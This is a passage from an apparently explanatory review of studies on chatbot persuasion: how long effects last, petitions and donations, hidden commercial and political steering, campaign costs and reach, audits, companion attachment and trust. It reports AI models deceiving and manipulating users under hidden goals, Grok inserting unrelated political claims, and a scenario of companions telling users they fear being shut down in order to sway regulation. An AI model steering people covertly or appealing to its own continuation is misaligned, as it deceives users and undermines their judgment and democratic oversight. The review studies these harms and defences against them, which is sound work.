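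How much the effects shrank after a week depended on the question. The effect on warmth fell by more than half, and the effect on willingness to act fell from 0.23 SD to 0.04 SD, but the effect on agreement with statements about equal rights was 0.09 SD both times. After adjustment for people missing from the follow-up, none of the later estimates was distinguishable from zero. The trial therefore gives no good evidence of a lasting effect, but it also can't show that people's opinions about rights returned to where they had been.

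The agent built by Offer-Westort and colleagues was simpler. It detected which topic a person had raised and replied with a suitable message from a prepared set of information and stories about other people's experiences. The scripts came from those that allies of transgender people had used in the original canvassing. The estimated effects were positive after statistical adjustment, but the two groups lost different shares of their members, and in the worst case there was no effect. Neither team has shown that a machine can produce change that lasts three months, as canvassers did in Miami.

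### Why some changes last longer

The conspiracy experiments are the clearest exception to rapid fading, possibly because a correction removes a specific reason for a belief. Someone who thinks the World Trade Center must have been blown up because burning jet fuel can't melt steel may learn that steel loses much of its strength long before it melts. The old argument won't persuade them again unless someone has a good reply to that correction. But a person who hears ten arguments for a higher minimum wage will probably hear reasonable arguments against it within weeks.

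The effects of stories may also last longer than those of other arguments. *Durable attitude change using active processing* compared arguments from consequences, moral duties, emotions and stories, and surveyed people after one, seven and eighteen weeks. Most of the changes remained after a week. At seven weeks, only stories had a detectable effect when each kind of argument was tested separately, although the four kinds combined still had one at eighteen weeks. The seven-week result fits the record of human deep canvassing and the transcripts from the immigration study, but it is weak evidence on its own, because one kind of argument can pass a statistical test that the other three narrowly fail even if its effects are no more durable.

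The thesis also found that people who remembered the conversation vividly had changed more, but remembering the argument accurately was not linked to greater change. People may keep a conclusion after forgetting how they reached it. Lin and colleagues asked people what they recalled of their chat about Harris or Trump. Those who remembered something kept slightly more of their shift in candidate rating, but the difference could easily have been due to chance.

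A third possibility is that changes last when people knew little about the subject beforehand and hear little about it afterwards. Few people have a settled view on selling kidneys, and few would have come across the subject in the news during the next eighteen weeks. In the contest with experts, AI's immediate lead over humans was bigger among people who knew less about the policy (7.0 points against 5.4), but that doesn't show whether their changes lasted. Lin and colleagues tested more directly whether later news wipes out persuasion. If it does, people who followed the election closely should have lost more of the effect, but there was no clear sign that they did.

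These explanations are hard to separate because conspiracy theories, kidney markets and presidential candidates differ in many ways. To separate them, one team would have to test all three topics with the same chatbot and the same delay. The study of moral judgements, in which the effect seemed to grow, adds little evidence because it had about 50 participants, the researchers removed two outliers, and the result at two weeks was barely statistically significant.

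### Signing petitions and giving money

Even a lasting change of opinion may not affect what a person does. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* tested this with 14,779 British adults and eight real petitions, on causes such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. Participants talked to an AI for about seven minutes. To sign a petition, they then had to go to a separate website, enter their name and email address and agree to receive messages from the organisation behind it.

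Compared with a chat about something non-political, the persuasive conversation raised the share of people who signed a petition by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. It also led people in the first experiment to give the organisation about 8 pence more from their bonus. When the researchers let people raise more money by clicking up to 100 times on a screen, those who had talked to the persuasive AI clicked only about two more times. This effect depended largely on one petition.

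The AI methods that changed attitudes most were not clearly better at getting people to act. Across the 15 combinations of model and instructions in the first experiment, the correlation between attitude change and signatures was 0.05. Across the eight strategies in the second, it was 0.18. Neither correlation was distinguishable from zero, but with so few points, either result is also compatible with a real correlation of about 0.5. Because the correlations compare methods rather than individuals, they also don't show whether the people who changed their minds were the ones who signed.

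Other results from the study strengthen the case that changing attitudes and getting people to act are separate effects. Attitudes changed mainly among people who had not supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already supported it. The conditions in which people said they learned the most changed attitudes the most (a correlation of 0.87) but didn't produce more signatures. Getting people to plan when and how they would act raised signing by 21.2 percentage points, and letting the AI combine all the strategies raised it by 23.7.

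A chatbot can get people to act without changing their minds if they already agree but haven't yet done anything. How long the effect lasts hardly matters for a single action such as signing a petition, because the signature still counts even if the person has lost interest a week later.

Whether the effect lasts matters more if a charity wants people to keep giving. In the fundraising contest, Claude raised 14.7 pence more per person than professional canvassers. About four and a half months later, Hackenburg and colleagues gave the same people another pound and asked again how much they would like to donate. Neither Claude nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on this second gift, and Claude's lead was down to 1.4 pence, with an interval from −2.2 to 5.0. If 14% of the lead had survived, as with AI's effect on attitudes, it would have been about 2 pence, which the experiment was too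 imprecise to distinguish from zero. The effect on donations may therefore have faded at much the same rate as the effect on attitudes.

### Whether a change spreads to other views

Signing a petition is a weak test of how deeply people were persuaded, because it takes little effort and most of the extra signatories already agreed. Lin and colleagues also asked people how they felt about the candidates' parties or voters, which the chatbots had not been told to argue about. In the United States, people felt the same about Democrats and Republicans whether they had talked to the chatbot for Harris or the one for Trump. In Canada, people who talked to the chatbot for the Liberal leader felt about 2 points warmer towards the Liberals than those who talked to the one for the Conservative leader, and about 4 points cooler towards the Conservatives. In Poland, each chatbot made people feel about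 5 points warmer towards its candidate's voters.

These effects are smaller than the changes in people's ratings of the candidates, and the researchers measured them only straight after the chat. But they suggest that a conversation can carry over more easily where voters' loyalties are less fixed. Costello, Pennycook and Rand also found some carry-over. After a chatbot argued against one conspiracy theory, people became less inclined to believe others it had not mentioned.

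A more demanding test is whether people learn to judge new claims for themselves. Rani, Danry and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, had people decide whether news pictures and their headlines were real or fake. In each of three sessions over four weeks, participants judged four items alone, discussed them with a chatbot, and then judged new items without help. Of the 105 people who started, 67 finished and passed the attention checks.

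Talking to the chatbot raised people's accuracy on the items they discussed with it by about 21 percentage points, but didn't make them better at judging new items. By the last session, their accuracy on new items straight after using the chatbot was 15.3 points lower than in the first session, mainly because they missed more fakes.

That decline may not be a lasting loss of skill. The study had no group that did the same tasks without AI, so tiredness or boredom could explain some of it. Scores from the start of each session, before anyone had used the chatbot that day, are a better guide. They fell by 6.8 points over the four weeks, with an interval from a loss of 15.3 to a gain of 1.7. This makes a large improvement unlikely and leaves real harm possible but unproven. The chatbot seems to have convinced people about particular pictures without teaching them to spot new fakes.

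The AI's style of conversation may have been partly responsible. In an exploratory analysis, people whose chats contained more guiding questions were better at spotting fakes on their own, while those who got the answer at once were worse. Mahjabin and Baten also built their conversation around questions that made people reason for themselves, which a persuader who only wants agreement has little reason to do.

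### What 14% retention means for a campaign

In the invented tram campaign, the chatbot gained 10 supporters for every 100 people who talked to it. The 14% figure comes from ratings, not votes, but if supporters disappear as fast as ratings fall back, only 1.4 of the 10 would be left ten months later. A campaign that needed 40 extra votes at that point would have to hold about 2,900 conversations instead of 400.

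Chen and colleagues paid about $3.68 per conversation, including the cost of running the model. At that price, each extra supporter costs about $37 if counted on the day of the chat and about $263 if counted ten months later. The later figure could be as low as $140 or as high as $1,200, because the share of the initial effect that remains could be anywhere from 3% to 26%.

A campaign could avoid most of this loss by waiting. If 40% of the effect were left after a month, a supporter would cost about $92. But human canvassers who waited until the last weeks of American general elections usually persuaded nobody, and the chatbots for Harris and Trump had much smaller effects than those in Canada and Poland. The best time to start a conversation may therefore be early enough to persuade more voters but late enough that much of the effect lasts until they vote.

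The alternative is to keep talking to the same people. Suppose the chatbot talks to each person once a month for ten months, with the last conversation a month before the vote. The result depends almost entirely on what the later conversations do:

| Untested assumption | Extra supporters per 100 people at the vote |
|---|---|
| Each conversation only restores the original effect | 4 |
| The effects add up, and each loses 60% of what remains every month | About 7 |
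| The effects add up, and each falls to 40% after one month, then slowly to 14% after ten | About 21 |

The last row is probably too optimistic for the campaign. It assumes the tenth conversation is as persuasive as the first, although the chatbot would have used its best arguments by then. In the quiz contest, people became less willing to follow Claude's advice after seeing it argue for wrong answers. The calculation also assumes everyone keeps coming back, and opponents of the tram seem the least likely to.

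No published follow-up has tested any of the three assumptions. In the closest experiment, by Velez and colleagues, eight weeks of covert steering moved opinions about a tenth as far as one openly persuasive conversation, but the chatbot seldom had a natural opportunity to raise the subject. To find out whether the effects of repeated persuasion accumulate, researchers would have to give people one, three or ten openly persuasive conversations on the same issue and survey them all several months after the last.

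## Hidden steering in the laboratory and in ordinary use

In most experiments so far, a chatbot argued about a subject that researchers had presented to participants. A company that wanted to influence its users would probably be less open. Its assistant might answer a question about commuting and add a favourable remark about a proposed tram line, without mentioning that the company wanted the line built.

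A chatbot can hide its aim without lying. It argues openly if people can tell which conclusion it is steering them towards, even if some of its claims are false. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) defines manipulation as influence that deliberately bypasses or weakens a person's ability to reason, and treats deception about facts as one kind. It says rational persuasion needs transparent goals as well as good evidence. By that standard, the remark about the tram is not rational persuasion, even if it is accurate.

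Steering that ignores the subject of the conversation is easy to spot. In May 2025, Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments, and newspapers soon reported it. Stealth persuasion is harder to spot because the assistant doesn't disclose its aim and pursues it only when the subject fits.

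### Sponsored books

The largest effects of undisclosed steering come from shopping. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 regular readers of e-books to choose one book from a catalogue of 5,495. The software had randomly labelled a fifth of the books it showed them as sponsored. Some people used an ordinary search engine, and the rest talked to a chatbot running on one of five leading models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. Afterwards the researchers asked people whether the system had favoured any books and, if so, which ones. The last column of the table shows what share of the books each person named were actually sponsored, averaged across people, with those who noticed no bias counted as zero.

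| How the system promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Correctly identified promotion |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine, listed first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, shown first with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and to hide its aim | 40.7% | 9.5% |

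Someone choosing at random would have picked a sponsored book about 20% of the time. Replacing the search engine with a chatbot therefore made little difference until the chatbot had instructions to persuade.

The warning and labels reduced the effect by 5.7 percentage points, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. But given the standard errors, the true reduction could be about 12 points, so labels may help somewhat. Salvi and colleagues tested the labelled and hidden versions about three weeks after the others, on new participants, which makes comparisons between the two rounds slightly less reliable.

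The chatbot succeeded a third less often when it had to hide its aim, mainly because the models pushed less hard. Models told only to persuade wrote 67 more words about a sponsored book than about its rivals, while those also told to hide their aim wrote 29 more. When hiding their aim, the models also tailored their praise to the customer less often and mostly stopped giving rival books perfunctory descriptions. Such differences in wording statistically accounted for all but 1.7 points of the 20.5-point gap in success. Heavily favouring one product means visibly neglecting the others, so a chatbot that has to look impartial can't use some of its most effective methods.

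The models' persuasion rarely relied on fabrication, which was only 3 percentage points more common in descriptions of sponsored books than of other books. The tactics most closely associated with success were describing rival books blandly and adding caveats about them. The study did not randomise these tactics, however, so the association may not be causal. For example, a customer who already liked a sponsored book may have prompted the chatbot to say more about it.

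The researchers then offered everyone a dollar in place of the book. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no reliable difference between the five groups, so hiding the aim lowered the share who picked sponsored books but not how much people valued what they had picked. Salvi and colleagues conclude that the chatbots created genuine conviction, since persuaded customers kept their books as often as anyone else. That seems too generous, because the books cost $7.40 on average and more than 60% of every group preferred a dollar, so most people can't have cared much which book they chose. After the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share keeping their book fell by about another 5 percentage points in the three persuasion groups.

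### Manipulation in Google DeepMind's tests

Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested topics that matter more to people. They ran nine experiments with 10,101 people in the United States, Britain and India, who discussed a public policy, an investment or a food supplement with Gemini 3 Pro. The model always had a hidden goal. For one group, the researchers told it to pursue that goal with particular manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt. For another, they told it not to deceive people or make things up. A control group read cards that also favoured one side.

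In the policy conversations, an AI judge found manipulative tactics in 30.3% of replies when the model had been told to use them and in 8.8% when it had not. Yet the two versions changed people's views on policy about equally well, and both did better than the cards.

The extra manipulation did help in some of the other conversations. On investments, it strengthened the views of people who already leaned toward the model's position, but it didn't win over more of the others. On supplements, only the manipulative version changed people's minds more often than the cards did.

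Some tactics may have backfired. Users changed their views less often in conversations where the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more often where it disparaged opponents or made users doubt their surroundings. But these are correlations, and Akbulut and colleagues did not correct them for the number of comparisons. A model may also turn to fear because someone is already resisting.

The experiments could not test serious harm, because deliberately harming participants would be unethical. The researchers invented the funds, supplements and charities. The policy results suggest that a model with a hidden goal can do much of its persuading with one-sided but ordinary arguments. A safety test that only counted manipulative phrases would miss those arguments. A test in a single country could also mislead, since results in India differed from those in Britain or the United States in 22 of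 24 comparisons.

### Writing assistants with opinions

An assistant can also influence people through their own writing. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant that the researchers had set up to suggest text favouring one side. The assistant affected the opinions in their posts, according to independent judges, and shifted the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards.

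Two later experiments, with 2,582 people in total, had a similar result. People's attitudes moved towards the position of a biased autocomplete tool, according to the researchers' summary reproduced in beSpacific's *Biased AI writing assistants shift users’ attitudes on societal issues; Synthetic Sources*. The topics included the death penalty and whether felons should vote, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Mor Naaman, who worked on the 2023 study, called it "the subtlest of manipulations" and told Science News that few people realise the AI is pushing them.

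One possible explanation is that people come to believe what they have just argued. Deep canvassers try to use the same tendency when they get voters to state a conclusion aloud. But the researchers chose the topics and surveyed people right after they finished writing, so the experiments don't show how long the change lasts, or how often people use autocomplete to write about issues like the death penalty rather than routine matters like meetings.

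### Eight weeks with a steered assistant

The best evidence on stealth persuasion in ordinary use comes from Velez and colleagues, who built an assistant with web search, voice chat and other features of commercial products. They emailed 4.97 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and 4,423 enrolled. Recruits who already used another chatbot could import a summary of their preferences. Everyone then used the assistant for four weeks to get to know it.

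The researchers randomly assigned 3,160 of these people to three groups for the next eight weeks. For 1,422 people, the assistant had secret instructions to argue against whatever they thought about universal basic income, a policy of regular, unconditional cash payments to everyone. Another 1,106 used an unmodified assistant. The remaining 632 also used an unmodified assistant, but at the end they had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income as part of a survey. Everyone earned $4 for each week in which they had at least ten conversations.

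The secret instructions limited the assistant to bringing up basic income at most once per conversation, in a sentence or two, and only if the person was already discussing something like jobs, taxes or automation. Velez and colleagues chose the subject to give stealth persuasion a good chance of working. Most Americans have not thought much about basic income, politicians in both parties have endorsed similar ideas, and conversations about money and work offer many chances to mention it.

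The table compares people who received each kind of persuasion with people who received none. The support figures show movement towards the side the assistant argued for.

| | Eight weeks of stealth persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Attitude to basic income | 0.034 SD | 0.36 SD |
| The same, in points on a five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Support for $1,500 a month for every adult | 1 pp (−1.6 to 3.7) | 21 pp (16.9 to 24.9) |
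| Feeling that the AI was trying to persuade | 0.13 SD | 1.55 SD |
| Feeling that the AI was biased | 0.12 SD | 1.28 SD |

The open conversation had about ten times the effect of stealth persuasion. The stealth effect was statistically significant only because the researchers had planned to test for movement in one direction, and its 95% confidence interval starts at zero. Seven weekly surveys during the eight weeks detected no effect.

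The weak result probably wasn't due to a badly written instruction, because a similar one worked when people discussed the subject it covered. During the first four weeks, the researchers had instructed the assistant to speak well of social media and paid people to discuss social media with it. This moved attitudes by 0.17 SD, and 0.10 SD remained three weeks later.

#### People who never received the message

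People seldom gave the assistant a chance to raise basic income, and it did so in only about 3.4% of the stealth group's 92,308 conversations. After five weeks, two-thirds of the group had never encountered the subject, although the researchers had expected nearly everyone to. For all three groups, the researchers then added economic news to a daily digest and suggested economic topics on the home page. By the end, 40% of the stealth group had still not received the message.

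The average person in that group had about 65 conversations. If openings had been spread evenly, a rate of 3.4% would have given about 89% of people at least one. The actual share was 60% because some people often talked about money and work while others hardly ever did. A subject can therefore come up quite often on a platform even though a large share of its users never discuss it.

Other political subjects would have given the assistant even fewer chances to steer users. The war in Iran came up in 0.7% of conversations, immigration in 0.3% and abortion in 0.04%, compared with 1.8% for economic problems and 4.5% for everyday matters of money and work.

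#### People who received it and hardly moved

Low reach explains only part of the gap. People in the stealth group were 51 percentage points more likely to hear the assistant argue its assigned side at least once. If the instructions affected only the people who heard it do so because of them, the average effect on those people was about 0.07 SD (0.034 ÷ 0.51).

If each of them had moved as far as the people in the open conversation, the average for the whole group would have been 0.51 × 0.36, or about 0.18 SD. Missing half the audience therefore halved the effect, and weak persuasion of the other half reduced it by another factor of about five.

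One likely reason is that the stealth conversations included less about basic income. In a typical one, the sentences that named it totaled 54 words, compared with 212 in the open chat. This fits the finding that chatbots persuade mostly by supplying a lot of information.

Timing is another reason, and it makes the comparison somewhat unfair to stealth persuasion. The researchers measured the effect of the open conversation within minutes, while a passing remark might have been weeks old by the final survey. About a quarter of those surveyed had given the assistant an opening within the previous 24 hours. Among them, the estimated effect on people who heard the argument was 0.14 SD, or two-fifths of the effect of the open conversation. This estimate is only suggestive, because people's own behaviour determined who was in the subgroup. Open persuasion also fades, and if it kept 40% of its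 effect after a month, as in several earlier studies, that effect would be about 0.14 SD too. Velez and colleagues planned a survey four weeks later that would have measured this, but cancelled it because the stealth effect was so small.

Hearing the message more often didn't seem to help. The researchers used people's conversations from before the experiment to predict how many openings they would provide. The third with the most predicted openings averaged 1.87 persuasive conversations, compared with 0.78 for the third with the fewest, but the stealth instructions had no larger effect on them. This evidence is limited because the two groups differed by only about one short remark, and the margin of error is wide enough that the effect could double with a moderate increase in predicted openings. The trial shows that a couple of remarks have little effect, but its results can't be extended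 to someone who hears fifty.

#### What people noticed

The stealth group rated the assistant as slightly more biased and more intent on persuading them than the control group did. They were also slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. Each difference was between 0.11 and 0.13 SD, larger than the effect on their views of basic income. But they trusted the assistant as much as the control group did, and their use of it did not detectably drop.

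Concealment doesn't seem to have been a worthwhile trade-off. The open conversation was about ten times as persuasive as the hidden steering and aroused about ten to twelve times as much suspicion, so concealment reduced both by roughly the same proportion. An assistant's owner might still prefer concealment, since users would soon leave an assistant that lectured them every day.

#### Easier or harder than real life

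Velez and colleagues point out that some features of the trial made persuasion easier than usual. People had weak opinions on the subject, the researchers paid them to keep talking, and the new digest steered them towards economics. Stealth persuasion would probably have a smaller effect in a prominent election.

Other features of the study made steering people harder. The researchers changed only the assistant's instructions, whereas a company could train the model itself to persuade, or have it draw on slanted sources. Participants had used the assistant for only four weeks, and had read in the consent form that they might encounter persuasive information. A company could also favour one side of politics in general, which would give it far more opportunities to steer people than favouring a single policy, but would also give outsiders more chances to notice.

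The trial is therefore good evidence that one short, hidden instruction won't transform public opinion within two months. It's much weaker evidence about an assistant that a company has designed for persuasion and that people have relied on for years.

### What a conversation costs

A campaign without an assistant of its own has to find people to talk to, and its costs depend on how it recruits them. Chen and colleagues estimated that persuading one voter cost $74 with ordinary advertisements on Meta's platforms, $53 when the advertisements offered a dollar for a chat, and $48 on the research website Prolific.

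Prolific, the cheapest source, was also the smallest, with about 110,000 active American users. A campaign that talked to all of them would gain about 5,500 votes. A month of YouTube advertisements could reach 42 million people and gain about 21,000 votes, under the researchers' very cautious assumption that a video keeps only 1% of the effect it has in a survey.

The researchers' estimate of $100 per voter for a video also assumes that a thousand views cost $50, a figure from campaign staff who had bought advertisements during the 2024 elections. Google's figures were $2.70 to $8.10. At those prices, the video would cost between $5 and $16 per voter, with the 1% assumption unchanged. The estimate for the chatbot assumes that people who click on an advertisement are as easy to persuade as paid participants, although Chen and colleagues found from the transcripts that the people who clicked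 were less engaged. Ordinary advertising was therefore probably cheaper in 2025. Newer models are more persuasive, but they would have to be several times as persuasive to match its cost per voter.

### How often people discuss elections with a chatbot

The owner of a popular assistant avoids these costs, but can argue openly about an election only when users bring it up. The most detailed public figures on how often they do are for Claude, Anthropic's assistant. Free Systems' *Mapping America’s Political Conversations with Claude* analyses data Anthropic released for April and May 2026. Velez and colleagues cite a later Anthropic count from the last week of September, and Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) covers Election Day in November.

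| Period in 2026 | Subject | Share of US Claude conversations |
|---|---|---|
| April and May | Politics and public records | About 0.5% |
| Late September | Requests for advice on how to vote | 0.01% |
| Late September | Elections or voting | 0.51% |
| Late September | Politics, policy or social issues | 5.75% |
| Election Day | Elections or voting | More than 5% |
| Election Day | Politics, broadly defined | About 10% |

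In the spring, politics ranked 66th out of 189 topics, level with home furnishing. Only 3% of political conversations ended in advice or a recommendation, while nearly half ended in an explanation. Free Systems also found that in states with a May primary, the share of conversations about politics was about a fifth higher than it otherwise would have been.

From those primaries, Free Systems guessed that politics might reach 0.7% of conversations in November. The share on Election Day was far higher, though the categories differ. Conversations about elections were about ten times as common that day as in late September. An average over several months is therefore a poor measure of how many voters consult a chatbot when they are about to decide. Not all of these conversations offer a chance to persuade, since many people only wanted practical information, such as how to register.

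The topics people ask about may matter more than how often they ask. Anthropic reports that people were much more likely to want help deciding on low-profile contests, such as judicial races and ballot measures. Human campaigners also persuade people far more easily on ballot measures than in general elections.

Views differ on how persuadable these users are. Velez and colleagues expect people who raise politics with a chatbot to be the most politically engaged, and so the hardest to persuade. A reader of Free Systems' analysis argued that people ask about things they are unsure of, so an answer they asked for should influence them more than one they didn't. Both could be right, depending on the race. A keen partisan who asks about the race for governor has probably already decided how to vote, but may know nothing about the candidates for county judge.

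### Reach multiplied by effect

An invented example shows how these figures combine. A state with 10 million voters is about to vote on a ballot measure. Four million of them use the same assistant, and each has ten conversations a week with it in the eight weeks before the vote. The company that runs the assistant wants the measure to pass, and 2 million of these users don't yet support it.

The company could copy the trial and have its assistant slip in a remark wherever one fits. In the trial, this moved support by 1 percentage point across everyone assigned to it, which here would be 20,000 votes. The assistant could instead argue openly, but only with people who ask how to vote. If each user has 80 conversations and 0.01% of conversations include that question, the assistant would reach at most 0.8% of users. It could also argue openly with everyone who mentions the election. That happens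 in 0.51% of conversations, or about 0.4 conversations per user, so if everyone who raises the subject does so twice, the assistant would reach about 20% of users.

| What the assistant does | Users reached, of 2 million | Effect on those reached | Votes gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden remarks when they fit | About 1 million | 2 pp | 20,000 |
| Open argument with people who ask how to vote | 16,000 | 21 pp | 3,400 |
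| Open argument with people who mention the election | 400,000 | 21 pp | 84,000 |

The largest of these gains is 0.84% of the electorate, which would be enough to decide a close vote but not a lopsided one.

The figures are rough. The margin of error for the hidden remarks estimate runs from a loss of 32,000 votes to a gain of 74,000. The 21 points come from a survey taken immediately after a conversation about an unfamiliar policy, so the last two rows assume that people vote before the effect fades. In a presidential race, where the chatbots for Harris and Trump raised support by about 2 points or less, the last row would fall to about 8,000 votes. But the September rates leave out the rush of questions just before the vote, when persuasion has the least time to wear off.

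In this example, open argument reaches fewer than half as many people as hidden remarks but gains about four times as many votes. A company might therefore find it tempting, even though it would give hundreds of thousands of people a conversation that they could recognise as one-sided, save and send to a journalist.

### Defences

Suspicion gives people some protection against persuasion by chatbots. ChatGPT was less persuasive about economics when people believed it was politically biased, and a short warning about manipulation also reduced political persuasion. Labels are less reliable, since more than half of the shoppers who saw them still chose a sponsored book.

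Longer training may help more. In *Train Yourself as an LLM*, Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026) had people play a game in which they took the role of a language model and went through the stages of its training, including learning to use emotional appeals. A control group watched a video about the history of AI. All 274 participants then talked to a chatbot that asked for a charitable donation, tried to get money from them for no good reason, or recommended a particular hotel.

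The game lowered the odds of being persuaded by 42%, which would turn a 50% chance into about 37%. The estimate is uncertain, with an interval from almost no effect to a reduction of about two-thirds. People also met the chatbot in the same session as the game. Among those who paid, players gave more than the control group to the charity and less to the chatbot that had no good reason to ask. That would be ideal, since a defence shouldn't make people reject good requests too, but these subgroups were small.

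Outside audits can detect stealth persuasion even when users don't notice it, because it has to appear in what the assistant writes. Auditors can send the assistant the same everyday questions every month and look for changes in its answers. If an assistant brought up basic income in 3.4% of ordinary conversations, a sample of 200 would include about seven that mentioned it, which would probably lead an auditor to look into the cause.

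Omissions are harder to catch. The shopping chatbots were most successful when they described rival books blandly and with caveats, and no single reply of that kind looks suspicious. Auditors would have to compare how an assistant treats competing options across many conversations. They would also need to imitate real users with long histories, because a company could choose to steer only the people it expected to be receptive. Salvi and colleagues therefore suggest that auditors examine the hidden instructions as well as the replies, which would require companies to give them access.

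## Long-term reliance on assistants and companions

Barnes expected AI to influence people mostly through months of trusted contact rather than through one clever argument. Two of her tests describe a companion with as much influence as a partner and an assistant that people trust more than their friends. In both cases, people would have to grow attached to the AI or depend on it, and then adopt opinions that its owner had chosen. Several trials since 2025 have measured attachment and dependence, but they provide much less evidence about opinions.

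### Attachment to a companion

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk, Davidson and colleagues had 2,028 British adults talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They adjusted the internal workings of Meta's Llama model to make versions that ranged from cold and formal to very warm. The warm versions joked, spoke as if they had feelings and expressed interest in the user. The table shows how much higher people scored with the warm versions than with the cold ones, on scales from 0 to 100.

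| Measure | Difference in points |
|---|---|
| Finding the chatbot engaging, first session | 11 |
| Finding the chatbot engaging, twentieth session | 4 |
| Feeling that it understood them | 10.3 |
| Sadness when conversations ended | 6.0 |
| Seeing it as a friend more than a tool | 14.5 |
| Intending to seek AI companionship in future | 5.8 |
| Believing that AI really is conscious | 4.9 |

The warm versions lost much of their appeal over the month, but people became sadder about parting from them, especially in the last week before they lost access. About 23% of all participants came to want the chatbot more while liking it less. Kirk and colleagues estimated that combining a warm chatbot with personal conversations caused this pattern in one extra person for every 11 users.

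Most people's attachment was mild, and on average they still saw the chatbot as more of a tool than a friend. At the end they could spend extra time saying goodbye to it, and 44% did. The odds were about half as high in a separate group who had talked to the chatbot only once, which implies that roughly 28% of them said goodbye. Much of the farewell was therefore probably ordinary politeness. Barnes's companion test runs for months, so four weeks of short, paid sessions can't show whether half of users would eventually form a real bond.

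Before the trial, 33% of participants had used AI for company or emotional support in the past year, but only 4% did so daily. If a companion shifted its daily users by 10 percentage points on some question, the average effect across all adults would be 0.4 points. But most people who sought company from AI used general-purpose products such as ChatGPT, so the same product could become both Barnes's companion and her assistant.

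A companion would have more influence if it also drew people away from friends who might disagree with it. Trials so far give little sign that companions do this. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) followed 183 people for 21 days and found no significant overall effect on their social health or relationships. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial with 981 people, run for OpenAI and MIT. The kinds of chatbot use assigned to participants made no significant difference to how they fared. Those who chose to use the chatbot most did worse, but people who are already lonely may use chatbots more.

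#### Beliefs about AI itself

The last row of the table is the closest the Kirk trial came to measuring a change of opinion. Most participants still thought AI isn't conscious, but those with a warm chatbot were somewhat less sure. Some of the 4.9-point difference may be because the cold versions lowered belief. The trial detected no such difference among people who had only one conversation, a month earlier. This suggests that repetition matters, though their conversation was also much less recent.

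This belief could have political consequences. Barnes imagined companies fighting regulation by having companions say to their users that they were afraid of being modified or shut down. A user who half believes that a companion has feelings might well oppose the regulation without anyone having to argue with them about it.

Some participants also spent the month debating British policies with the chatbot. The trial measured how attached they became and how they felt, but its results don't cover whether their policy views changed. A similar trial could test Barnes's prediction fairly directly by adding a few policy questions and randomly choosing which side the chatbot took.

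### Trust and a record of being right

Barnes's assistant earns trust by being right about things its user can check. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested a version of this that takes less than an hour. Students answered 30 questions on science, logic and probability, such as whether the Earth would be smoother than a billiard ball if shrunk to the same size. Each then discussed five of the questions with GPT-4.5, which had instructions to argue for a particular answer.

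In the first four discussions, the AI was always right for some students and always wrong for others. The first two experiments also had a group for whom it was right half the time. In the fifth discussion, it argued against whatever the student had answered. Some students saw the correct answer after every discussion, and others never did. The table shows how many students gave in during the fifth discussion.

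| Question | Saw correct answers | After four right answers from the AI | After four wrong answers from the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student was unsure | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| Student was unsure | No | 90% | 89% |
| Student was sure, and correct | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| Student was sure, and correct | No | 38% | 48% |

Students who never saw the correct answers trusted an AI that had been wrong four times about as much as one that had been right four times. When they felt sure of their own answers, they accepted the AI's true claims much more often than its false ones (81% against 48% in the third experiment), but rejecting a false claim didn't make them warier of the next one.

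The third row comes closest to Barnes's prediction. The students had seen the AI proved right four times, and it then persuaded two-thirds of them to abandon a correct answer in which their average confidence was 95%. Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in AI starts high and that people mainly lose it when they see mistakes. That fits most of their results, but the bottom two rows suggest that trust can also grow. The AI gave both groups in the middle column four correct answers, but 67% of the students who saw proof that the answers were correct gave in, compared with 38% of those who didn't. With about 50 people in each group, chance would rarely produce a gap that large.

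Users therefore may not be able to rely on experience to expose a biased assistant. An owner could keep the assistant accurate on recipes and train times, and slant it only on questions whose answers users can't easily check. Users would often see it proved right and seldom see it proved wrong. Jones and colleagues note that political and personal questions may never get a decisive answer, while the results of career or diet advice come late and have many causes. Even students who knew the AI had often been wrong couldn't tell whether it was making mistakes or had been instructed to mislead them, and they rated the two explanations about equally likely.

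People also gave AI advisers more credit than human ones for a good record. In the fourth experiment, adults recruited online took advice from either GPT-5 or another participant, and all saw the correct answers. On the last question, 90% gave in to an AI that had always been right and 55% to one that had been right half the time. For human advisers, the figures were 51% and 45%, a difference that could be due to chance. The human advisers were strangers with no special knowledge, and some supported true answers with invented facts, so a well-informed friend might do much better.

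The experiments don't test the step that matters most for politics, which is whether trust earned on puzzles carries over to political issues. The AI built its record on puzzles and then used it on another puzzle, in which nobody had a personal stake. Someone who trusts an assistant on physics may still ignore its opinion on immigration. To test this, researchers could vary an assistant's accuracy on everyday questions for several months, then have it argue for one side of an obscure local issue. If Barnes is right, the more accurate assistant should change more minds with the same argument.

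### Following advice

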